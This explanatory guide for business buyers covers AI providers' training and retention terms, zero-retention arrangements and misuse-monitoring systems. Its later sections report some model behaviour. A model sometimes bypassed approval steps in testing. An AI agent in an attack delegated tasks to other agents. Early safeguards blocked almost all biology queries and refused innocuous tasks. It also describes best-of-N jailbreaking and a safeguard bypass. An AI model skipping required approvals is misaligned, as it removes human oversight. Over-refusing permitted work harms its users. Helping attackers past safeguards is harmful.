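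De-identified data matters more with AI vendors than with the large providers. The training clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's business contracts have no exception for customer content with the names removed, whereas IPsoft's right to train depends on such an exception. Venable points out that de-identified data can still contain confidential or valuable information. For example, a lease without the tenant's name and address still contains the rent, the break date and any unusual concession the landlord wanted to keep confidential.

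In a version of its terms on file with a reseller to the US government, Google allows itself "and its Affiliates" to use a customer's suggestions about the service without restriction. Readers shouldn't assume that this clause also covers the customer's files.

### Training and retention are independent

The earlier example, in which a law firm had a no-training promise and a month's worth of its leases stored on OpenAI's servers, is only one of four possible combinations of training and storage.

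| | Provider keeps the content | Provider does not keep the content |
|---|---|---|
| **Trains on it** | A consumer Claude chat with model training on, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years | A consumer chat that the user deletes after a model has learned from it |
| **Does not train on it** | A file uploaded through OpenAI's API, which stays until the customer deletes it | A recording sent to OpenAI's transcription endpoint, which leaves no log and no stored copy |

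The top right cell may surprise people, since deletion sounds final. Deleting a chat does not retrain a model that has already learned from it, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer may therefore go on benefiting from data it no longer holds. The paper counts three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both personal data and the algorithms built with it, though none involved a developer of large language models.

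Opting out also may not cover earlier conversations. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises to exclude new conversations from training after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about old ones.

### The account type sets the default

OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro) unless they opt out. A lawyer who pastes a lease into a personal account has therefore probably allowed OpenAI to train on it, whereas the firm's own account would not have. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats. A programmer who has opted out in ChatGPT may also have to check Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has separate settings for sharing a full working environment.

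Paying for a service does not necessarily keep a customer's data out of training. OpenAI may train on chats from Plus and Pro subscribers, although King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default. At OpenAI, the terms that govern the account determine whether the company may train on its chats. Software teams can make a similar mistake with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because Anthropic applies consumer terms when someone signs in with a Free, Pro or Max account.

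Anthropic's consumer default has also changed. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* reported in December 2024 that the company did not train on consumer or business customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out. Advice about consumer chats based on the 2024 default was therefore wrong within a year.

Some data can also be used for training after a user opts out. Under consumer terms quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic still trains on anything these users send as feedback and anything it flags for safety review. OpenAI has the same exception for feedback, and it applies to the entire conversation. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that incognito chats are not used for training, even if the user has left training on.

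King and colleagues checked how common this pattern is across the industry. They studied the six American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, they followed links and opened new accounts to find other documents that governed its consumer chatbot. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

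The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default and typically exclude enterprise customers' data. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice inside the chatbot, and their comparison table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They also contradict themselves on Google, reporting no clear way to opt out in their text but listing one in their table. Even trained privacy researchers evidently found these documents hard to classify.

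The most useful finding for buyers may be how scattered the information was. Piecing together OpenAI's practices took six documents. The companies also differed in what they counted as training material. Google reserved the right to train on files consumers uploaded, while Microsoft excluded them. The study covers what companies disclosed about consumer products, so it isn't evidence of what they did with the data and is only indirect evidence about business contracts.

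*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. Software compared each version with the one before, and two researchers sorted the resulting 3,463 sentence-level edits by subject. Most edits concerned what the provider collects or what applies to particular regions and audiences. Many coincided with product launches, and some followed action by regulators. For example, OpenAI added notices about model training a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023.

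Some of the edits were very small. OpenAI removed "may" from a sentence in its European policy about aggregating data and later put it back. In May 2025, Mistral, a French provider, deleted a sentence promising "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training. Mistral trained on inputs and outputs from its free tier but not its paid one, so payment determined whether it trained on a user's data, which was not the case at OpenAI.

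Tao and colleagues also found that the policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than ordinary software policies in 2019, and required college-level reading. In 2025, about three quarters of the policies' sentences contained at least one word from a list of vague terms such as "might" or "sometimes". This measure is crude because an honest description of an optional feature may well need the word "might". Few users seem to act on the policies. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training.

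### The clauses lawyers now negotiate

Large providers' standard business terms already ban most training on customer content, so negotiation probably matters most with other AI vendors. Morgan Lewis suggests clauses that ban training completely, require opt-in consent, or limit the categories of data a vendor may use. A customer can also ask for audits and for training to stop when the contract ends. The firm stresses that owning data is different from controlling it. A customer can keep full ownership of its leases and still grant a right to train on them that outlasts the agreement. The customer should therefore ask whether the vendor can retrain or purge a model on request.

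Venable is more willing to let vendors train. It recommends considering a private model, which is trained on one customer's data and serves only that customer, although this may cost more. It warns most strongly that a vendor that trains a shared model on personal data may become a controller instead of the customer's processor. Under some US state laws, this could also count as a sale of personal data. A clause that looks like a minor right to improve the service could therefore require the customer to rewrite its own privacy policy.

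Both documents are short advice pieces from firms that sell contract work, and neither shows how often customers obtain these clauses. Venable also overstates one risk when it writes that a model typically "memorizes" its training data. Models can usually repeat only a small part of that data word for word.

### Reading a licence as permission to train

Customers can also make the opposite mistake of reading permission to train into terms that don't grant it. Online services need a licence to copy, store and modify what people upload in order to display files or convert them to other formats. The wording often sounds alarming. For example, people who share a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, grant OpenAI an irrevocable worldwide licence to "use, test, store, copy, translate" and otherwise handle its contents. Running a public catalogue of GPTs requires most of these rights.

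Still, readers can reasonably worry that "improve" includes training when they see the word in a provider's terms. OpenAI's consumer terms let it use content to "develop, and improve our Services", and OpenAI does train on consumer content. Its business contract uses almost the same words to rule training out.

In August 2023, a technology blog drew attention to changes Zoom had made to its terms that March, which few people had noticed. One clause gave Zoom a broad licence to use customer content for purposes that included machine learning and artificial intelligence. Another allowed it to train models on technical data about how people used the service. Many users concluded that Zoom was training AI on their calls and that they had no way to refuse.

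Zoom replied that customers owned their content and that it trained on it only with consent. An account's administrator could give that consent when turning on new AI features. Zoom also added a sentence promising not to train its models on audio, video or chat content "without your consent". This didn't satisfy critics, since a patient or a job applicant on a call has no say in what the host's administrator accepts. Later that week Zoom dropped the consent exception and promised not to use customers' calls, chats, shared screens or attachments to train its own or other companies' AI models. Eric Yuan, the chief executive, blamed a failure of internal process.

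Some users correctly read Zoom's original terms as permitting training. Others concluded that Zoom was already training on everyone's calls, which the terms alone didn't show. Zoom's first reply addressed whether it was already training but did too little for users concerned about what the terms allowed.

Slack, the workplace messaging service, had a similar dispute in May 2024. Its privacy principles stated that it analysed customer data, including messages and files, to develop AI and machine-learning models. To opt out, a customer had to have a workspace owner email Slack. After complaints spread online, many people took the page to mean that private messages were being used to train a chatbot.

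Slack answered that the models in question recommended channels and emoji and ranked search results. Its generative product, Slack AI, used outside suppliers' language models, which Slack ran on its own infrastructure and did not train on customer data. Slack then rewrote the page to separate the two kinds of model and kept the email opt-out.

Slack's users were right that it trained on customers' messages, but they were wrong about the kind of model. A model that suggests an emoji is far less able to repeat a client's secret than one that writes paragraphs. Slack could truthfully have promised throughout that it did not train "generative models" on customer data, even though it was training other models on that data.

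## How a retention promise can change after signing

Zoom rewrote its terms within a week of the complaints about them. A provider can make its terms less protective just as quickly, and a buyer who signed for zero data retention (ZDR) may find that the next model is available only with retention, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Whether such a change breaks a promise depends on which document contains the promise and what the buyer agreed to about changing it.

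### Which document binds

A hospital that buys access to a model might sign an order form, a main agreement, a data processing agreement and an amendment that grants zero data retention (ZDR). These usually link to further terms on the provider's website, and a sales representative may have sent a slide promising "zero retention". The documents are unlikely to match exactly, so commercial contracts normally contain clauses that settle which of them counts.

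An order-of-precedence clause determines which document controls when they conflict. Suppose the ZDR amendment promises that the provider stores no prompts, while a page of online documentation lets the provider keep suspected child abuse images. If the amendment ranks first and doesn't mention the page, the hospital can argue that the exception doesn't apply to it. But if the amendment defines ZDR "as described in the documentation", the exceptions on the page become part of the promise.

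Under an entire-agreement clause, the signed documents are the whole agreement and replace anything either side said earlier, so a promise made only on a sales slide usually isn't part of the contract. The promise may still have some legal force, since courts often let a buyer sue over a fraudulent statement despite such a clause, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that were never in a contract. But neither remedy is quick. A buyer who relies on a sentence from a sales page should copy it into a document that both sides sign.

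When the terms are at a web address, the buyer also has to know which version applies. If the contract refers to the page "as updated from time to time", the provider can edit part of the contract without a new signature. The buyer should at least save a dated copy. Some change clauses require an email and a month's notice, while others treat posting the new terms as notice and continued use as consent. American courts don't always enforce the second kind. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that the company had posted on its website without telling him. A corporate buyer whose own lawyers had signed a clause allowing posted changes would have a harder case.

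None of these clauses helps much if the provider doesn't change the contract but releases a new model on different terms. A zero data retention amendment may cover only certain services or models. The buyer keeps everything it signed for, but the promise gradually covers less of what the buyer wants to use.

Finally, most contracts let a provider keep data for longer when the law requires it. A judge doesn't need the buyer's consent.

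### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

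According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers using ZDR endpoints. Team was a plan for businesses, so a small law firm on Team would have lost its usual deletion schedule, while a large one on Enterprise would have kept it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports OpenAI's explanation that the ZDR customers were exempt because it had never had their data.

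The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. If a firm deleted a chat in June 2025 and expected it to be gone by July, the chat may therefore still have existed long after the order ended.

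OpenAI didn't breach its contracts, because its terms allow it to keep data when the law requires it. But the order overrode its promise to delete data later, while OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers whose data it had never stored. This is probably the best practical reason to prefer zero data retention (ZDR) to a short retention period. The following June, Anthropic asked its ZDR customers to give up ZDR if they wanted its best models.

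### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its term for models capable enough to fall under extra rules. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated that the company would keep every prompt and output for 30 days on every platform that offered the models, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

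The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already kept their data. It affected only organisations with ZDR that chose to use the new models. These customers had to turn on retention for a particular workspace (a division of their account), and their other workspaces kept ZDR. On Microsoft Foundry, they had to create a separate Azure subscription. Older Claude models stayed under the existing agreements.

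*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a report by the research firm Forrester for its corporate clients, says the requirement "overrides existing zero-retention agreements". That is true of traffic to the new models, but a hospital that stayed with an older model was unaffected that day. Forrester's more worrying warning is that any AI vendor can switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. A bank that never chose Fable 5 could then find it running inside its contract-review software. Forrester advises buyers to demand precise disclosure of the models and data flows in a product, and to tighten the retention terms for products that call another company's model. Harvey also deals with the problem by leaving Fable 5 off until a customer's administrator enables it.

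Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each may look unremarkable on its own. State espionage and data extortion can also involve long series of requests that a safety classifier cannot connect if it checks them one at a time. Anthropic later added that some cases involved credentials stolen from its business customers, which are hard to spot without a record of normal use.

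Customers objected, mostly because of their own duties of confidentiality. According to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Companies also told Anthropic that letting another vendor hold their data meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts. Some work with material that only their cleared staff may read, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports.

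Willing's further claim that storing proprietary data in this way violates the GDPR, the European data protection law, is too strong. The GDPR limits why and for how long a company may keep personal data, but it doesn't ban all 30-day storage by suppliers. Only some buyers would have struggled to justify the storage.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule requiring data logs. It saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules, but called the rule essential.

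### From August to the present

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and announced on 19 August that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for finding misuse across related requests without showing staff the content. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning to soften its own rule.

Anthropic designated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as Covered Models on 31 August. The next day, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that would move the stored data to cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. Anthropic had worked on EFS with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*,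 the banks' security chiefs wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at it. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

The first customers received EFS on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). By then Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, another Covered Model. A business that wants to use it now has these options:

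- **The default.** Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the data stays with the cloud company.
- **Temporary ZDR.** Anthropic offers this to eligible customers for their own internal business applications, as a transition to EFS. It may "modify or withdraw" the arrangement. AI vendors can pass it on to their customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic.
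- **EFS.** This is in public beta, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. Customers apply through a form, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that completing it doesn't guarantee access.

A hospital that is using Fable under temporary ZDR shouldn't promise its patients anything that depends on it for the next three years.

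### How the two monitoring systems work

With the customer-controlled version of EFS, a request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt and the model answers. Anthropic's existing safeguards check that request by itself.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 bucket. The customer sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit logging. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner keeps a copy.
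3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, or an AI agent breaking into a database that its user never asked it to open. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud company runs this monitoring.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect it from storage or feed it into the system they use for other security alerts.
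5. The customer's own staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

Pogorelec adds that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the content, and that nobody uses it to train models or classifiers. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing, reading and moving the data.

Reports differ on how long customers must keep the logs under EFS. Europa Press reports a 30-day requirement, while The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers store the logs under their own retention policies. Buyers should ask for any required retention period in writing.

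OpenAI's PSP is broadly similar. OpenAI keeps its existing checks on single interactions and adds automated monitoring across related ones. For customers with ZDR, the content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and its own staff don't have. Either way, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can share the relevant conversations to support an appeal.

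The clearest difference is what the provider learns. OpenAI describes receiving a limited signal. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, and doesn't specify what, if anything, Anthropic receives. A security firm whose legitimate work looks like an attack would want to know whether it could lose its account over a false alarm.

Neither design prevents the provider's software from reading the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, and customer-managed keys don't change this by themselves. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and Anthropic then uses it, with a log entry for each operation.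 The customer gains control and a record, but a buyer could easily take "your own keys" to mean that Anthropic can't read the data.

Technical measures can make such promises easier to check. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on these systems, recommends confidential computing, which isolates data while a program processes it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running. He argues that these give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates seem especially relevant to buyers, since a monitor that returns only a category this year could return more after a new release.

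Customers can't tell from the name EFS alone where their data is stored. In the September announcement, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separate options. An AI vendor could say it uses EFS after turning on only one of them, so its customers should ask which ones it uses.

### OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR

OpenAI has the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular model for a particular customer, with advance written notice. Its developer documentation lists two arrangements that can apply if it does so. This is less reassuring than its August announcement, which made OpenAI look like the company that kept zero retention while Anthropic abandoned it.

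Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff don't review the content unless the law requires them to. For at least some requests, OpenAI may keep a sample of ordinary traffic as well as flagged content. OpenAI reserves the right to impose this arrangement and doesn't limit that right to particular kinds of risk.

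OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and people may read that content. Retention of other content does not change.

| Arrangement | Where the content sits | Who controls the keys | Can the provider's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
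| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | With Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, if eligible and if it sets this up | Yes, through a controlled process, for example after a flag |
| EFS with customer-owned storage | Customer's cloud account | Customer | No |
| OpenAI ZDR with PSP | Customer's infrastructure | Customer | No |
| OpenAI Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure | Encrypted, but the documentation doesn't name the key holder | Only if the law requires it |
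| OpenAI Safety Retention | Flagged content with OpenAI | Not specified | Yes |

OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images also applies under Private Retention. Only three OpenAI endpoints are eligible for Private Retention or Safety Retention, so a customer that also uses OpenAI for transcription should find out what would happen to its recordings.

Both companies can require retention from a customer that signed for zero data retention. Anthropic did so publicly for everyone who wanted certain models, while OpenAI can do so privately, for one customer and one model at a time. OpenAI's approach affects fewer customers but is harder to plan for, because the documentation sets no minimum notice period and other customers may never hear of the change. A buyer negotiating with OpenAI could reasonably ask for 60 days' notice and the right to leave without a penalty.

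### The headlines and the page

Willing's headline in September was "Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement." In November, Bonifacic (2026) titled an article *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Covered Models page shows that "softens" is more accurate than "drops."

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
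|---|---|---|
| Models listed | 2 | 6 |
| Default retention | At least 30 days | At least 30 days |
| ZDR | Not available where customers can access these models | Same sentence, plus a temporary option for eligible customers |
| Storage under the customer's control | Not mentioned | EFS, in phases |

The main retention clause is the same in both versions, apart from the title of a linked article. Anthropic kept the requirement but added ways for some customers to avoid having Anthropic hold the data, and the default now covers three times as many models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* correctly reported that the June policy would continue for non-enterprise subscribers. A small firm that read only Willing's headline and started using Fable through an ordinary API account would have a month of its prompts stored on Anthropic's servers.

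The November page is also easy to misread. The clause near the top rules out ZDR wherever customers can access Covered Models, but the offer of temporary ZDR comes at the end. A hurried reader could conclude either that ZDR is unavailable or that it is on offer.

Anthropic also changed the accompanying help article, with much less publicity. In June, Anthropic promised that employees could not access conversations unless its systems flagged them for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. By July, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allowed human review only through a controlled path, "for example" when automated systems flagged potential harm. The new wording dropped "serious" and turned a closed list of reasons into an open one. It also omitted an earlier assurance that reviewers' tools prevented them from copying or downloading the data.

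The exception to deletion also grew. In June, Anthropic could keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. From July, Anthropic could also keep data that an automated system had flagged. This could make a large difference, because its general policy says it may keep flagged content for up to two years. However, the November Covered Models page still refers to a safety investigation. If a contract incorporated both pages, a lawyer would need the order-of-precedence clause to work out which test applied.

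The changes in wording may only describe more accurately what Anthropic was already doing. A customer couldn't tell whether the practice itself had changed, because the June, July and October versions of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* all give 9 June 2026 as the date the policy takes effect. A buyer who saved the page on the day of signing could at least have seen that the wording was different.

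EFS also makes the term "zero data retention" less precise. Anthropic's developer documentation now calls the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". Under EFS ZDR, the customer's cloud account stores prompts and responses for Anthropic's software, or a cloud company's, to scan. "Zero" refers to what the provider retains. A contract that grants "ZDR" should specify which one.

### Whether the retention is justified

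The safety argument for keeping some record is strong. Pogorelec cites a September threat report from Anthropic on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI describes much the same risk, even though it had a commercial interest in showing that its rival's rule was unnecessary. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told reporters that somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. A check that has no record of the first conversation will probably miss the connection. Anthropic also accepted a commercial cost, which makes it less likely that safety was a pretext for collecting data. The company denies ever having trained on business data without permission.

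Retention can also help customers. Retained data can help a provider notice that a company's account credentials have been stolen. It can also help a human reviewer clear a false alarm that might otherwise lead the provider to restrict a legitimate account.

The strongest objection to the June rule concerns where the data was stored. A thief can steal any stored prompt, and a court can demand it, as the ChatGPT order showed. Customers also had to trust definitions of harm that Anthropic wrote and could revise. Forrester linked the 30-day window to a White House order on sharing frontier models with the government before release, and called safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts. But a matching number of days is weak evidence that the government would see anyone's prompts.

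EFS weakens Anthropic's original position. If automated systems can find the same patterns in storage that the customer controls, safety is a reason to keep the data somewhere, but not necessarily with Anthropic. Anthropic may have needed several months to build a safe alternative, which would make the June rule a reasonable stopgap. Even so, customers who had signed for ZDR had to choose in the meantime between using the new model and keeping ZDR.

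Storing logs with the customer also has drawbacks. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on PSP, argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigating incidents to the customer. A bank with a large security team can manage that, but a 12-person AI vendor may not read its alerts. The logs could also become evidence in a lawsuit against the customer, which wouldn't have had them under the older ZDR unless it chose to keep its own. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could obtain the logs in a suit against the provider.

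The customer may also be the attacker. An alert that goes only to the customer is useless if a criminal opened the account, though it helps against a thief with a stolen password. OpenAI's category-and-severity signal partly addresses this, as does restricting EFS to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A central store might still reveal a group that spreads its work across several companies' accounts, which monitoring each customer's storage separately could miss.

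How much this matters depends on how many attacks each company's monitoring across requests caught that single-request checks had missed, and how many it would have caught with seven days of data instead of 30. Neither company's announcement includes these numbers.

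## What safety claims and certificates tell a buyer

Anthropic and OpenAI monitor patterns of requests so they can stop people from using their models for cyberattacks or weapons. Providers often mean this kind of safety when they call a model "safe". A hospital choosing software to draft discharge letters would probably worry more that the software will leave out an allergy, or that the supplier will lose patients' records.

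### Three meanings of "safe"

"Safe" can refer to misuse prevention, where the provider stops anyone, including people the hospital will never deal with, from using its model to cause a catastrophe. It can also refer to product behaviour, where the drafting software does the job the hospital bought it for without inventing a diagnosis or obeying instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Or it can refer to data security, where the supplier guards the records competently. A model can still get a dose wrong even if it refuses every question about nerve agents and its supplier has excellent data security.

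When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as "made safe for general use", referring to the model's safeguards against misuse. The company also reported a low rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in automated tests. That result has some bearing on how a product built on the model will behave, but Anthropic did not promise that the model would handle questions about allergies safely.

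| Claim | Who assesses | What the assessment covers | Kind of safety it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red-teamed" | The provider, contractors, sometimes a government body | Attacks on one version during a testing period | Usually misuse prevention |
| "Safeguards" | Mostly the provider | The topics the provider chooses to block, which it can change at any time | Misuse prevention |
| Frontier safety framework | Mostly the provider, against its own thresholds | Catastrophic risks from a particular model, usually before release | Misuse prevention |
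| Accuracy rate | Usually the seller | Errors, as the seller defines them, in a sample of outputs | Product behaviour |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | An outside accounting firm | The design of selected controls on one date | Data security |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An outside accounting firm | The design and operation of selected controls, usually over 6 to 12 months | Data security |
| Certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | An outside certification body | How an organisation manages AI, usually for three years with yearly checks | Product behaviour, indirectly |

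### Red-teaming and frontier frameworks

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The word "red-teamed" alone leaves out who attacked the system, for how long, and what they found. Anthropic gave more detail for Fable 5. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. Specialist firms hadn't found one either, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. One partner sent the model single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

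Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable for everyone until 1 July. A hospital that relied on Fable for its discharge letters would have lost access for almost three weeks.

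Anthropic's red-teaming claim was still accurate, since the testers had found no universal jailbreak and Amazon's technique was narrow. Anthropic showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But a buyer who had shortened "no universal jailbreaks" to "can't be jailbroken" would have been wrong within the week. Professional advisers also leave out such details. Forrester told its corporate clients that testing had found no universal jailbreaks but didn't mention the British institute's progress.

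A red-teaming result also applies only to the version the testers attacked. Before bringing Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the safeguards before and after this change and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. A buyer should ask for the test date as well as the result.

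A frontier safety framework is a provider's published policy for handling catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. Anthropic's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets risk tiers that call for stronger protections. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the company applied the policy to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Experts and automated tests probed whether the model could help create chemical or biological weapons, and an exercise paired biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the next tier and kept its existing safeguards. Outside researchers did some of the testing, but Anthropic wrote the tiers and made the decision.

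These frameworks have some legal force. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish one and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. One wrong dose falls far below that threshold, so a hospital can't infer from a framework that anyone has tested for wrong doses.

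The Fable 5.1 announcement reports, less prominently, that the model could still sometimes bypass approval steps in testing, and that Anthropic's automated audit offered less visibility into very long tasks and settings where several agents work together. These findings should interest more buyers, and a property company whose agent needs a manager's approval before sending rent notices should read them first.

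### When safeguards limit the buyer

The word "safeguards" often refers to restrictions on what the customer can do, though it sounds like protection for the customer. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They also redirected suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic notified users each time and said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

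That average covers all of Fable's users, most of whom rarely ask about viruses or malware. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a hospital laboratory might have run into the restriction all day. Security staff had similar trouble. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, a research head at IBM, complained that Fable refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Anthropic's defence is that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

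Anthropic has narrowed the restrictions since then. In August, it cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own testing, mostly on everyday health questions and clinical tasks. With Fable 5.1, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards and began letting them search for software vulnerabilities. Requests for exploits or penetration testing (authorised attacks on a company's own systems) still went to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current Fable model still has strong safeguards in both fields. Organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos through a vetting programme.

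Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help article that also covers Fable 5.1, lists virology, toxicology and drug design among the subjects that may still trigger a switch, and advises against using these models for professional biology research. Several details in it could surprise a buyer outside those fields:

- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files and search results. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a poisoning case could trigger a block with a toxicology report that she hasn't opened.
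- In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back.
- On the API, nothing switches unless the developer has set it up. A blocked request returns code 200, the web's usual signal for success, with a separate field giving the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the code could file an empty discharge letter as finished.
- Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those that its biology classifiers stop before the model has written anything.

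Choosing Opus instead doesn't avoid all of this. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar switch from Opus 5 and 5.5 to Opus 4.8.

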